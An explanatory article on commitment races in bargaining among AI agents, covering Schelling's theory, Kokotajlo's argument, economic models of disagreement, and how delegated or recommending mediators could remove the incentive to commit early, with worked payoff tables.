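# Mediators as a remedy for commitment races among AI agents

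## What a commitment race is

A commitment race arises when each of several agents gains by binding itself to a demand or threat before the others do, so that all of them bind themselves earlier than is good for them jointly. If two agents bind themselves to demands that add up to more than there is to share, they clash, which can leave both worse off than if neither had bound itself to anything. An agent is anything that chooses actions for their expected results, such as a person, a firm, a government, or an AI system acting for one of these or on its own account. The idea comes from bargaining theory. Researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI took it up because AI agents may come to negotiate with one another over large stakes, and may be able to bind themselves more firmly than people can.

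### Binding oneself as a bargaining move

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) studied the part of a negotiation in which more for one side means less for the other. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale, so each would concede rather than lose the deal. Each knows this about the other, but that doesn't determine which price they will agree on.

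The buyer can change this by giving up some of his freedom. Schelling imagines the buyer making an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000 to him, so he would walk away. A seller who learns of the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets a better result by having fewer options, which is the point of Schelling's remark that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

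A commitment is a step like this, by which an agent binds its later conduct so that it cannot or will not change course. It helps the buyer only if it is credible, meaning the seller can verify it or has good reason to believe it. A seller who has never heard of the bet may hold out for $19,000, in which case there is no sale. The commitment must also be hard to undo. Schelling pointed out that the seller could find the third party and offer him a small sum to release the buyer. The third party might well accept, since he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000.

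A threat is a statement that one will do harm unless the other side complies. Often the harm would fall on both sides, as when a union threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour, so it is unclear why anyone should believe the threat. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Effective Altruism Foundation, 2019) gives the standard analysis. Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by doing the harm. In a single encounter between rational agents, the target foresees this and ignores the threat. The threatener can make the threat credible with a commitment, which means removing its option to back down, or making that option worse for itself, and letting the target see that it has done so.

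The game of Chicken is a simpler example of the same logic. Two drivers head straight for each other. For illustration, a driver who keeps going while the other swerves gains 1, and the one who swerves loses 1. Both get 0 if both swerve, and each loses 1,000 if they crash. There are two stable outcomes, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, because neither could do better by changing only his own choice. Now the first driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view. The second driver will lose 1 if he swerves and 1,000 if he doesn't, so he swerves. But if the second driver misses this because he is pulling off his own steering wheel, they crash.

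The Effective Altruism Foundation observes that the choice whether to commit can itself be a game of Chicken, where committing to a threat is like driving straight and not committing is like swerving. Two agents are in much the same position if they must share 100 and each can either lock in a demand for 70 or wait.

Schelling also in effect described a commitment race, though he did not use the term. He imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final. If each side knows the other's limit, the advantage goes to whoever speaks first, because the other can only accept the offer or get nothing. He then supposed that the parties bargain by letter, and that an offer binds its author when he signs it but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. A buyer's final offer of $16,000 for a house can now cross in the post with the seller's final demand for $19,000.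 The sale then fails, even though neither party has misjudged what the house is worth.

### How the race arises

Daniel Kokotajlo set out the problem for advanced AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He did not claim to have discovered the problem, and traced discussion of it back to 2009. His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, in a narrow sense of the word, and runs roughly as follows.

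1. A consequentialist chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions. It does not care how its present options came about, for instance whether somebody narrowed them out of malice.
2. So when it learns of another agent's credible commitment, it gives in, provided that giving in is now the best option it has left.
3. A consequentialist that faces another consequentialist therefore gains by committing before the other does.
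4. Each of them has this reason to hurry, and so each commits sooner than would be best for them jointly, while it still knows little about the world, about the other, and about bargaining.
5. Commitments that agents make early and in ignorance of each other may turn out to be incompatible, and then the agents are stuck with an outcome that is bad for all of them.

Kokotajlo uses the words "cowards" and "bullies" for the second and third steps. He grants that the cowardice has limits in ordinary life, where even a consequentialist will not give a schoolyard bully its lunch money if that invites more bullying later. The argument holds only when the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, that giving in is still the better choice.

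An agent can break the second step for itself by resolving never to give in to threats. But that resolution is itself a commitment, and it protects the agent only if would-be bullies learn of it before they have bound themselves to a threat. The agent therefore has reason to make this commitment early too, and in its hurry it can get the commitment wrong. Two agents that each resolve to punish unfair demands, but have slightly different ideas of what is unfair, may meet years later and end up at war.

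The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to end the game by taking the larger part of a growing pot. Both would do well if they kept passing for a long time, but each has a reason to stop one move before the other. In the commitment race, the agents' understanding grows while they wait, as the pot does in the centipede game.

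Who moves "first" depends on which commitments each agent knows of, or can foresee, when it chooses, rather than on clock time. Each agent learns about the others at its own pace and makes choices along the way. Suppose one company switches on an agent in January and a rival will switch on another in June. The January agent studies the plans for the June agent and concludes that it will demand most of whatever the two have to share and never back down. If the January agent has not yet committed itself and cares only about consequences, it will give in to that demand before the June agent exists, so the June agent has effectively moved first.

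Knowledge can therefore be a handicap. Schelling noticed that the advantage may go to the letter-writer whom the other knows to be unreachable by mail, since news of a rival commitment cannot deter him from making his own. An agent in a commitment race thus has some reason to commit before it investigates what the others are likely to do, even though it needs that information to choose a demand they would accept. Kokotajlo thinks this pressure is especially strong in acausal bargaining, where agents never communicate and each acts on its reasoning about how the others decide. He argues that an agent cannot bluff there, because the others respond to its actual thoughts, and that it therefore always has a reason to commit before thinking further.

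### Why AI agents might bind themselves more firmly than people

Social scientists who write about commitment usually worry that there is too little of it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes the inability to make credible threats or promises as an important cause of failed cooperation, with examples from commerce to civil war. The "cross my heart" society was a thought experiment, and Schelling thought it remarkable that actual persons and nations have "no simple, universal way" to bind themselves. They can stake their reputation, sign a contract, or send a representative with no authority to concede, but each method is uncertain or only sometimes available.

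AI agents could come closer than people to making commitments they can't undo. A person who swears lifelong revenge may cool off, whereas an AI system that can rewrite its own code might delete the option of relenting. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes another route, in which an AI deploys a subordinate agent and binds it to instructions that outsiders can audit. Agents might also let each other read their programs before they act, so that each can check what the other will do instead of trusting its word. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". It helps parties cooperate when they could not otherwise trust each other, but it also makes extortion and brinkmanship easier and can make high-stakes decisions impossible to reverse.

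There are good reasons to doubt that AI agents will find it easy to make credible commitments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that language models can fail to follow instructions reliably, and that if a commitment rests on modifying an agent's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the user can still shut the agent down. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that an agent's code may not be fully open to inspection, or may change afterwards. Even fully readable code is not enough on its own. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that can read each other's programs and must each press a button. Without a further check, neither can be sure that the program it read is the one controlling the other robot. AI systems also lack the signs, such as visible anger, that show when people mean what they say. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will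 AI and Humanity Go to War?* that commitment problems are especially likely in a conflict between AI systems and humanity, though his subject is not bargaining among AI systems.

These doubts are less reassuring than they seem, because an agent can bind itself without being able to convince anyone that it has. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but neither can verify what the other has done until some time later. Each locks in the demand before discovering that the other has done the same.

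### How serious the problem is

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats, submission to threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, so we might expect the same of AI systems. He replies mostly that, as just described, AI systems could make more devastating and more believable commitments. He adds that some of them may be hard to retaliate against, and that reputation may restrain them less than it restrains us. Brutal threats and costly fights do also occur among humans, especially in anarchy, and he wants AI systems to do better than that. How much we can infer from human behavior depends on what explains it. If people seldom race to commit because they can't commit reliably, we can infer little about agents that can. If the reason is that people have learned norms against bullying, their behavior is more encouraging, at least for AI systems that pick up those norms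 from us.

Another objection is that capable agents would foresee the bad outcome, since even humans can, and would choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the incentive to commit early acts on an agent before it has become wise. An agent that will one day understand bargaining far better than any human may commit before it does. A better commitment is also hard to identify. A natural candidate is to demand 60%, with an escape clause to back down on finding that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would always help, since an agent may expect others who see the clause to exploit it by demanding more, and so leave it out.

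The reply about foolishness shows that agents will commit too early, but not by how much. Kokotajlo grants that they will weigh the wish to be first against the wish to learn more before doing anything drastic. He labelled his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", did not claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and said he was not certain the problem was a big one. He suspected that it might be, and that solving bargaining could even matter more than giving AI systems the right values. In an edit dated September 2020, he ranked the problem among the most important things to be thinking about.

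One proposed remedy is for the agents to give their commitments, or their right to act, to a mediator. The mediator is a third party or program that follows a rule announced in advance. Depending on the rule, it could reveal all the commitments at once, let each commitment depend on the contents of the others, or let the agents withdraw their commitments for a limited time. This is meant to leave an agent with little or nothing to gain by committing before the others, so that it can take time to think first.

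## Why committing first pays, and when it does not

What a mediator has to change depends on how much an agent gains by committing early, and why. A small game illustrates both. Two agents, A and B, share 100. Each either locks in a demand for 70 or waits. If both wait, they negotiate and split the amount equally. If only one locks in, the other takes the remaining 30, since the alternative is nothing. If both lock in, their demands add up to 140 and neither gets anything. The payoffs are illustrative, and the results calculated from them are not findings from the literature.

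| A's payoff, B's payoff | B waits | B locks in 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **A locks in 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

### Solving the 70–30 game

Suppose A cannot see what B is doing and thinks B will lock in with probability p. Locking in gives A an expected payoff of 70(1 − p), and waiting gives 50(1 − p) + 30p = 50 − 20p. Locking in is better when p is below 0.4, so an agent should lock in unless it thinks its rival is fairly likely to do the same.

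As in Chicken, the game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which one agent locks in and the other waits. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its share from 50 to 70 by locking in. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent locks in with probability 0.4, leaving the other indifferent between locking in and waiting. Both then wait 36% of the time, exactly one locks in 48%, and both lock in 16%. Each agent's expected share is 42, although each would get 50 if they could rely on each other to wait.

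If the agents choose in turn and the second sees the first's choice, the first gets 70 and the second gets 30. An agent would therefore give up as much as 40 to go first rather than second. The total is still only 100, so whatever an agent gives up to move faster, or loses by deciding in ignorance, reduces what the two agents get between them.

Larger demands leave both agents worse off. If the agents can lock in some other demand d between 50 and 100, each does so in the mixed equilibrium with probability (d − 50)/50. With a demand of 60, that probability is 0.2, the agents clash 4% of the time, and each expects 48. With a demand of 90, the probability is 0.8, they clash 64% of the time, and each expects only 18. A larger demand leaves less for an agent that waits, so agents have less reason to wait to avoid a clash.

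The race can do harm through exploitation, where the late agent is left with 30, or through a clash, where both agents have locked in and get nothing. Exploitation is three times as common in the mixed equilibrium, but it only moves 20 from one agent to the other, and each is equally likely to be on either side. Clashes therefore account for the whole fall in expected payoff from 50 to 42. Exploitation still matters, above all when one agent is reliably faster and the other is always left with 30. A remedy for clashes can make the race worse. If the earlier demand stands whenever both have locked in, and the later agent gets 30, both agents always get something. But locking in is then the better choice whatever the other does, and each agent does best to lock in as early as possible.

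### Three premises behind the advantage

The first mover gets 70 only if three things are true:

1. It cannot undo its commitment.
2. The other side learns of the commitment in time.
3. The other side adjusts to it.

Suppose A's lock holds only with probability h, and otherwise the agents split equally. B can take 30 now or hold out for an expected 50(1 − h), which is better when h is below 0.4. With h at 0.3, B holds out and each agent expects 35, so A has hurt itself by locking in. A penalty for backing down works only if it is large enough. If B insists on 50, a penalty of 20 will not keep A to its demand, because A would rather back down and net 30 than get nothing. Schelling suggested that a bargainer could make a commitment harder to escape by betting with many people instead of one, since the other side would then have to buy off all of them.

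B may also not learn in time that A has locked in. Suppose B learns in time with probability v, and otherwise locks in 70 for itself too. A expects 70v from locking in and 30 from waiting, so locking in is better only when v is above 3/7, or about 0.43. When no news can get through, committing first gives no advantage. The agents are then playing the game in the table, where each expects 42 in the mixed equilibrium and they can still clash. Schelling noted that two parties who fear a stalemate might agree to negotiate in secret, because a negotiator needs an audience to stake his reputation on a demand.

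Partial visibility can also cause conflict, even when each side knows exactly what the other wants. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studied a claimant who takes some share and a responder who sees only a noisy signal of how much. The responder must sometimes refuse, because if it always accepted, the claimant would take more than the responder would knowingly tolerate. If the errors in the signal follow a bell curve, solving Wolitzky's condition gives the lowest refusal rate possible in any equilibrium where the responder ever accepts. That rate is about 5% when the standard error is a tenth of the amount at stake, and about 30% when it is half. When both sides take turns making claims, he finds that a player does better if the other side sees her demand clearly and she sees the other's poorly.

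Finally, B may not adjust. Accepting 30 is better for B than getting nothing, but Schelling allowed for a seller who withholds the house "in sheer spite", and for an adversary too unintelligent to understand a threat. If B refuses anything below 50, A gets 0 by locking in and 50 by waiting. If A can't tell which kind of agent it faces, and a fraction r refuse, locking in yields 70(1 − r) on average, which beats 50 only when r is below 2/7. So if A knows that about three in ten agents refuse, it does better to wait, and the agents that would have accepted 30 get 50 too. If A wrongly believes r is below 2/7, it will lock in anyway and get 0 whenever it meets an agent that refuses.

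People behave as if greedy commitments were risky. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros in pairs. One student proposed a split and the other accepted or refused it. A refusal left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with none. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. A purely self-interested responder should have committed to 10 euros, but nobody did, and commitments stayed close to the equal split. When both students could commit at the same time, nearly all came to ask for 5 or 6 euros, and hardly any deals failed because of incompatible commitments.

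A preference for equal shares doesn't explain this, because proposers in the version without commitments claimed a good deal more for themselves. Chlaß and Miettinen think it more likely that the students returned each other's restraint, or cared about leaving each other a fair range of choices. AI agents trained on human behaviour might do the same. But the students were playing for small sums, and it would be rash to rely on such restraint when one side could take much more.

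### Disagreement in economic models

Economists have mostly asked what happens when agents do not know how firmly they will be bound. In the model in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982), two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, then decides whether to do so. Crawford found that when a large loss is unlikely, and commitments therefore rarely bind, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement.

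Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reproduced the result in a simpler version, where backing down is either free or too costly to consider. It is easy to check with numbers. Let each bargainer have a 20% chance of being stuck with its demand, and suppose B asks for 50. If A also asks for 50, it gets 50. If A asks for 60 instead, there are four cases:

- Both are stuck (4%), and A gets nothing.
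- Only A is stuck (16%), so B gives in and A gets 60.
- Only B is stuck (16%), so A gives in and gets 50.
- Neither is stuck (64%). Both give in and share the 10 left over, which brings A to 55.

On average A gets about 53, so it won't ask for only 50. If the chance of being stuck were 60%, the same demand would bring A only about 35. Dutta puts the threshold at a one-half chance of being stuck. Below it, every equilibrium involves some disagreement. Above it, agreement is possible, but so is an equilibrium in which the bargainers make incompatible demands and fail to agree whenever both are stuck.

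Dutta then changed two assumptions, allowing intermediate costs of backing down and letting both bargainers learn the costs, with only slight error, before deciding whether to concede. With these changes, disagreement disappears in many cases, including every case where both face the same cost. A greedier demand leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding, so the opponent is more likely to stick to its own demand, which discourages greedy demands. The models with only two possible costs do not capture this effect.

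*Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) assumes that commitments are irrevocable and carry a small cost. It finds two equilibria in which one side takes everything, and a symmetric one in which disagreement is very likely. Because of the cost, it is not an equilibrium for each side to commit to half. An agent whose rival has committed to half can get the other half without committing, so it saves the cost. The rival, now facing an uncommitted agent, does better to claim everything. In the version published in 2008, an attempt to commit succeeds only with some fixed probability. Dutta reports that both sides then demand the whole amount, and they clash whenever both attempts succeed.

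Commitments that wear off lead to milder results. In *Tough negotiations* (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen let commitments decay at random. The negotiators begin with incompatible demands and agree once one commitment has lapsed. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms are. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, found that as the power to commit shrinks towards nothing, the outcome approaches the generalized Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that maximises a weighted product of the two sides' gains. This is consistent with Crawford's result, since disagreement can be unavoidable and still very rare. In Dutta's version, there is always an equilibrium where disagreement happens only if both sides are stuck. If each side has a 5% chance of being stuck, that is once in 400 encounters.

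With more than two parties, the outcome also depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies negotiators who can declare in advance that they will vote against any proposal giving them less than some minimum. There is always an inefficient equilibrium if everyone must agree, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough.

### Who gets to be first

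The models of disagreement mostly have both sides commit at the same moment. Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) instead let two firms in a market choose when to commit. If one firm visibly fixes a large output, its rival does best by producing little, so each firm would like to lead. In their action commitment game, a firm can fix its output in the first of two periods without knowing whether the other is doing the same, or it can wait and see. Hamilton and Slutsky predicted that one firm would lead and the other follow, which corresponds to the 70–30 outcome. In their observable delay game, the firms first make a binding announcement of the period in which they will act. The prediction here is that firms choosing output both pick the first period to avoid being second, so neither gets ahead.

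Such predictions depend on the details of the game. Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, gave a counterexample showing that knowing whether each side's best response rises or falls with the other's action isn't enough to predict the order of moves. The prediction also requires that each side's payoff consistently rise or consistently fall as the other's action increases. In some forms of bargaining, the second mover even has the advantage. Miettinen and Perea found this in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, where both sides can commit visibly before every round of offers, at a small cost that rises with the share claimed.

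Laboratory subjects have been less eager to lead than the theory suggests. In *To commit or not to commit*, a test of the action commitment game, it was extremely rare for one player to lead and the other to follow. Players often produced the outputs expected of firms that choose simultaneously, and sometimes colluded. *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005) tested the observable delay game and found that a substantial proportion of subjects chose to act in the second period.

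### A model for AI agents

AI agents may be able to choose much more than a demand and a date. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who contest a resource, such as computing power or the contents of the specification for an AI they will train together. Each ends up with a bargaining program, a fixed procedure for choosing demands that may take the other agent's program as input. Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it might accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

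The model divides time at T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to. After T they bargain. Each credibly reports its demand and what it will do if bargaining fails, and they either divide the resource or lock in incompatible demands and carry out their fallback plans. The race takes place before T, when an agent can commit to constraints on its program, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, and prepare, for instance by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

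An agent can make a partial commitment before T. Alice can bind herself never to accept less than 50% and leave the rest open. She can also hand her remaining choices to a successor she has trained to follow a particular decision theory, or publish impartiality norms for her bargaining in a document that others can audit. A partial commitment lets her secure something early and settle the rest when she knows more. The 70–30 game allows only a complete commitment or none, so it overstates how much an agent has to decide in ignorance.

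Committing first helps an agent only if the other side learns of the commitment, and the other side can prevent that by closing the channel. Suppose Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but cannot yet credibly commit to it. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but he has reason to do so only if he expects it to influence her. So Alice visibly stops listening until she is ready. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky because Bob might do the same, and then neither would be deterred by the other's commitment.

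To simplify the model, DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible, that neither agent has private information, and that there are only two agents, so reputation plays no explicit part. But he does not assume that the agents commit at the same time, that their abilities stay fixed, or that they can read each other's source code. He also does not assume that they reach a Nash equilibrium, or that their beliefs about each other's commitments before T are accurate. He considers this one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining, and leaves the full case for later work.

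In the 70–30 game, the mixed equilibrium requires each agent to believe that the other will lock in with a probability of exactly 0.4. If each believes the probability is 0.2, both will lock in and clash, even though each responded correctly to its belief. If each believes it is 0.6, both will wait and get 50. The students in Jena played sixteen rounds, and their commitments became more compatible as they learned what others tended to ask for. Two AI agents that bargain only once, over something large, would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

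## What a mediator can and cannot do

A mediator could spare agents some of the guesswork in a one-off bargain by telling them what to do, or by doing it for them. How far this removes the race depends on the mediator's powers, and four kinds are worth telling apart:

- A recommending mediator suggests an action to each agent, which remains free to ignore it.
- A delegated mediator acts on behalf of the agents that give it the right to do so, and has no power over the rest.
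- A mediator for sealed commitments receives commitments that already bind their authors, keeps them hidden, and opens them all together.
- An arbitrator can enforce an outcome whether or not the agents agree to it.

An arbitrator could remove the incentive to lock in a demand in the 70–30 game by imposing a fine of slightly more than 20 on any agent that does so. An agent that locked in while the other waited would then get less than the 50 it would get by waiting, and waiting is already better when the other agent locks in. (As before, these results are calculated from the game's illustrative payoffs.) Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, point out that a mediator able to observe everyone and impose arbitrarily large fines can trivially make any outcome stable, but that almost no real encounter has such a mediator. Agents acting for rival governments, for instance,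 may have nobody above them who could collect the fine.

A mediator with money of its own can sometimes bring about the outcome it wants by promising rewards that it never has to pay. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, describe an earlier result that such promises can make any equilibrium of a game the outcome of dominant strategies, meaning choices that are best whatever the others do. In the 70–30 game, the mediator could promise A more than 30 if both agents lock in. A would then always lock in, B would wait, and the mediator would pay nothing. This prevents the clash, but only because the mediator has chosen B to get the 30. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, so the mediator would have to pay each agent a little over 20 to bring it about.

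### Giving a mediator the right to act

*Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) introduced the delegated mediator, a reliable entity that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf and then behaves in a way specified in advance. The mediator cannot enforce behaviour, since any agent can play the game directly.

*Mediators in position auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) gives a compact formal definition. Let N be the set of agents and Bᵢ the set of actions open to agent i. A mediator is a list with one entry, b_S, for every group S of agents that might delegate. The entry gives an action for each member of S, or a lottery over such combinations of actions. With two agents, A and B, the list has three entries, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. Adding the mediator creates the mediated game, in which each agent i either chooses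 an action from Bᵢ or delegates. If the agents in S delegate, the mediator plays b_S for them, and the others play the actions they chose. If everyone delegating is an equilibrium of the mediated game, the resulting outcome is called a mediated equilibrium of the original game.

A mediator's effect depends mostly on its entries for incomplete groups, which prescribe what the willing agents will do if others refuse. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs has no such entries. Mediators also differ in how much information they have about refusers. Peleg and Procaccia, in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, distinguish simple mediators, which receive only the identities of the refusers, from informed ones, which also receive the refusers' actions.

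### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation between language models, gives each agent 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other agent does, so two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 each.

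Now add a mediator that cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of a lone delegator.

| A's payoff, B's payoff | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gives A the same payoff as defecting if B cooperates or defects, and 2 instead of 1 if B delegates. It also beats cooperating whatever B does. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that no other choice ever does better and each does worse in at least one case, so A can delegate without predicting what B will do. Both agents defecting directly is still an equilibrium, because neither would gain by being the only one to delegate, though neither would lose by it.

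An agent gains nothing by committing early here. If A visibly binds itself to defect before B has chosen, B can still delegate at no risk, and the mediator will defect on B's behalf. A then gets 1, when it could have had 2 by delegating.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator's task is easy because defecting both punishes a player who refuses to delegate and best protects the one who delegated. Few games have this property. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz looked for games in which joint delegation passes a very demanding test: whatever the other players do, no group of players can find a joint move that is better for all its members. They call the Prisoner's Dilemma "in a way, the only example" where a mediator that knows only who has delegated can achieve this. So a mediator's success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence that it would stop a commitment race.

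### A coin toss in the 70–30 game

A recommending mediator can do nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since an agent told to cooperate would do better to defect. In the 70–30 game, it can prevent every clash by tossing a coin in public to decide which agent it advises to lock in and which to wait. Either way, the advice leads to one of the game's two stable outcomes, so neither agent gains by ignoring it. Each gets 50 on average, compared with 42 in the mixed equilibrium.

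A mediator can create a correlated equilibrium, a concept the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The mediator draws a set of actions from a known distribution and tells each player its own action, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in which two companies must choose a communication format for their negotiating agents. Each company prefers a different format. One format gives them payoffs of 5 and 3, the other gives them 3 and 5, and a mismatch gives each −2. Each expects 4 if a fair coin picks the format for both, compared with less than 1 if they randomise independently.

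Private advice can also reduce exploitation. If the mediator tells each agent only its own part, it can sometimes advise both to wait. An agent told to wait will obey if the other is likely enough to have been told to lock in. The mediator can have both wait up to three times in seven and split the remaining cases evenly between the two 70–30 outcomes. Each agent still averages 50 and they still never clash, but at that limit one agent ends up with 30 only four times in seven, instead of every time.

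The coin toss gives two uncommitted agents a better gamble than they would otherwise face, but it does not remove the advantage of committing first. An agent that visibly locks in before the toss gets 70 for certain, because the other agent then does best to wait whatever the coin shows. That is 20 more than the first agent could expect from the toss.

### What to do about an agent that refuses

A delegated mediator can have both agents wait, which no recommending mediator can do reliably. If both delegate, the mediator waits on behalf of each, and they split the 100 equally. The difficulty is deciding what the mediator should do when only one agent delegates.

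If only one agent delegates, the mediator can yield by waiting on that agent's behalf. Delegating then has the same results as waiting. An agent that expects the other to delegate can refuse, lock in and get 70 instead of 50, so joint delegation isn't an equilibrium and the mediator changes nothing.

The other option is to lock in a demand for 70 on the lone delegator's behalf:

| A's payoff, B's payoff | B waits | B locks in 70 | B delegates |
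|---|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 | 30, 70 |
| **A locks in 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A delegates** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

If B delegates, A now gets 50 by delegating, 30 by waiting and nothing by locking in, so joint delegation is an equilibrium. Delegating is never worse than locking in directly, but it can be worse than waiting, which makes this game different from the Prisoner's Dilemma. If B has locked in, A gets 0 by delegating and 30 by waiting. If A thinks B will lock in directly with probability q and otherwise delegate, A expects 50(1 − q) from delegating and a certain 30 from waiting, so it should delegate only if q is below 0.4.

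Peleg and Procaccia describe a similar threat as a "red button". In their example, three voters rank five candidates, and one voter lies about her ranking so that her favourite wins. The other two could respond by electing the candidate she likes least, but they also rank that candidate last, so once she has lied, they would rather accept the result. The threat can deter her only if it is certain to be carried out, for example by a mediator configured in advance to do so.

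Agents may be unwilling to let a mediator act for them if it punishes those who refuse to use it. In auctions for advertising positions, for example, a mediator could punish a refuser by entering very high bids for everyone else. Ashlagi and colleagues consider such mediators unrealistic and look for ones that never leave an honest client with a loss. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, give the example of a booking platform that sends all its users to the same restaurant to crowd out the one person who booked independently. An agent that delegates to such a platform may be left worse off so that somebody else can be punished.

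The threat can work even if retaliation is not certain. If the mediator locks in for a lone delegator only with probability x, a refuser that locks in expects 70(1 − x), which is less than the 50 it would get from joint delegation once x exceeds 2/7. At 30%, a refuser expects 49 by locking in and 44 by waiting, so joint delegation is still an equilibrium. A delegator that meets an agent already locked in now expects 21 instead of 0, which is still less than the 30 it would get by waiting. A small error about the probability can undo the deterrent, since a refuser that thinks it is 25% will expect 52.5 and lock in.

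McAleer and colleagues propose a mediator that does not punish. Each agent submits an action and says whether it delegates. The mediator changes the actions only if at least two agents delegate, and only in ways that leave no delegator worse off. With two agents, delegating an action is never worse than taking it directly. In the 70–30 game, if both agents delegate and demand 70, the mediator could replace the clash with an equal split. But it does not constrain an agent that doesn't delegate. If A visibly locks in without delegating, B's best reply is still to wait, and A gets 70.

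### Why the mediator must be committed first

In the table for the punishing mediator, the agents choose without seeing each other's choice, but in a race one of them may go first. Suppose the mediator has published its rule, and A locks in a demand for 70 before B has delegated. B can now delegate and get nothing, or wait and get 30. B waits, and A gets 70. Because B never delegates, the mediator has nobody to act for, and its threat does not deter A.

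If B has already delegated and cannot withdraw, and A knows this, A's best choice is to delegate too. The threat therefore works only if the mediator is bound to its rule, B is bound to the mediator, and A learns of both before it binds itself. If A learns too late, both agents get nothing. Delegating to a punishing mediator is itself a commitment to wait if the other agent joins and to lock in if it does not, so it depends on the same assumptions as any other attempt to commit first.

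An agent able to act first gets 50 by visibly delegating to the mediator and 70 by visibly locking in, so the option to delegate gives it no reason to hold back. Delegation does protect an agent that would otherwise have been too slow, but only if the mediator is open for delegation by the time either agent can lock in.

An informed mediator can see that A is already locked in and spare B a pointless clash. Such information does help in some settings. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz found that a natural class of mediators, which differ in what they know, can support fair and efficient outcomes in a very wide class of games. But if the mediator waits whenever it sees that a refuser has locked in, every agent knows that it can refuse, lock in and get 70. The mediator could instead yield only to agents that committed before it announced its rule. It would then need reliable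 evidence of when each commitment was made, and agents that foresaw the exemption would rush to commit before the announcement.

This problem arises in any game like Chicken, where the best reply to an aggressive commitment is to give way. In such games, a mediator can deter aggression only if it credibly commits, before the other agents do, to a response that is worse for the responder than giving way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a defector is to defect, so a mediator can still be useful if it arrives after the other agents have committed. Agents that can read each other's programs may be able to make similar conditional promises without a third party, but they would also have to make them in time.

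### Which outcome the mediator supports

Tewolde and colleagues combine known results to show that mediation can support any outcome that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the 70–30 game, mediation can therefore support the equal split, which gives each agent 50, compared with 42 in the mixed equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that symmetric games always have a mediated equilibrium that maximises the players' total payoff, according to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023).

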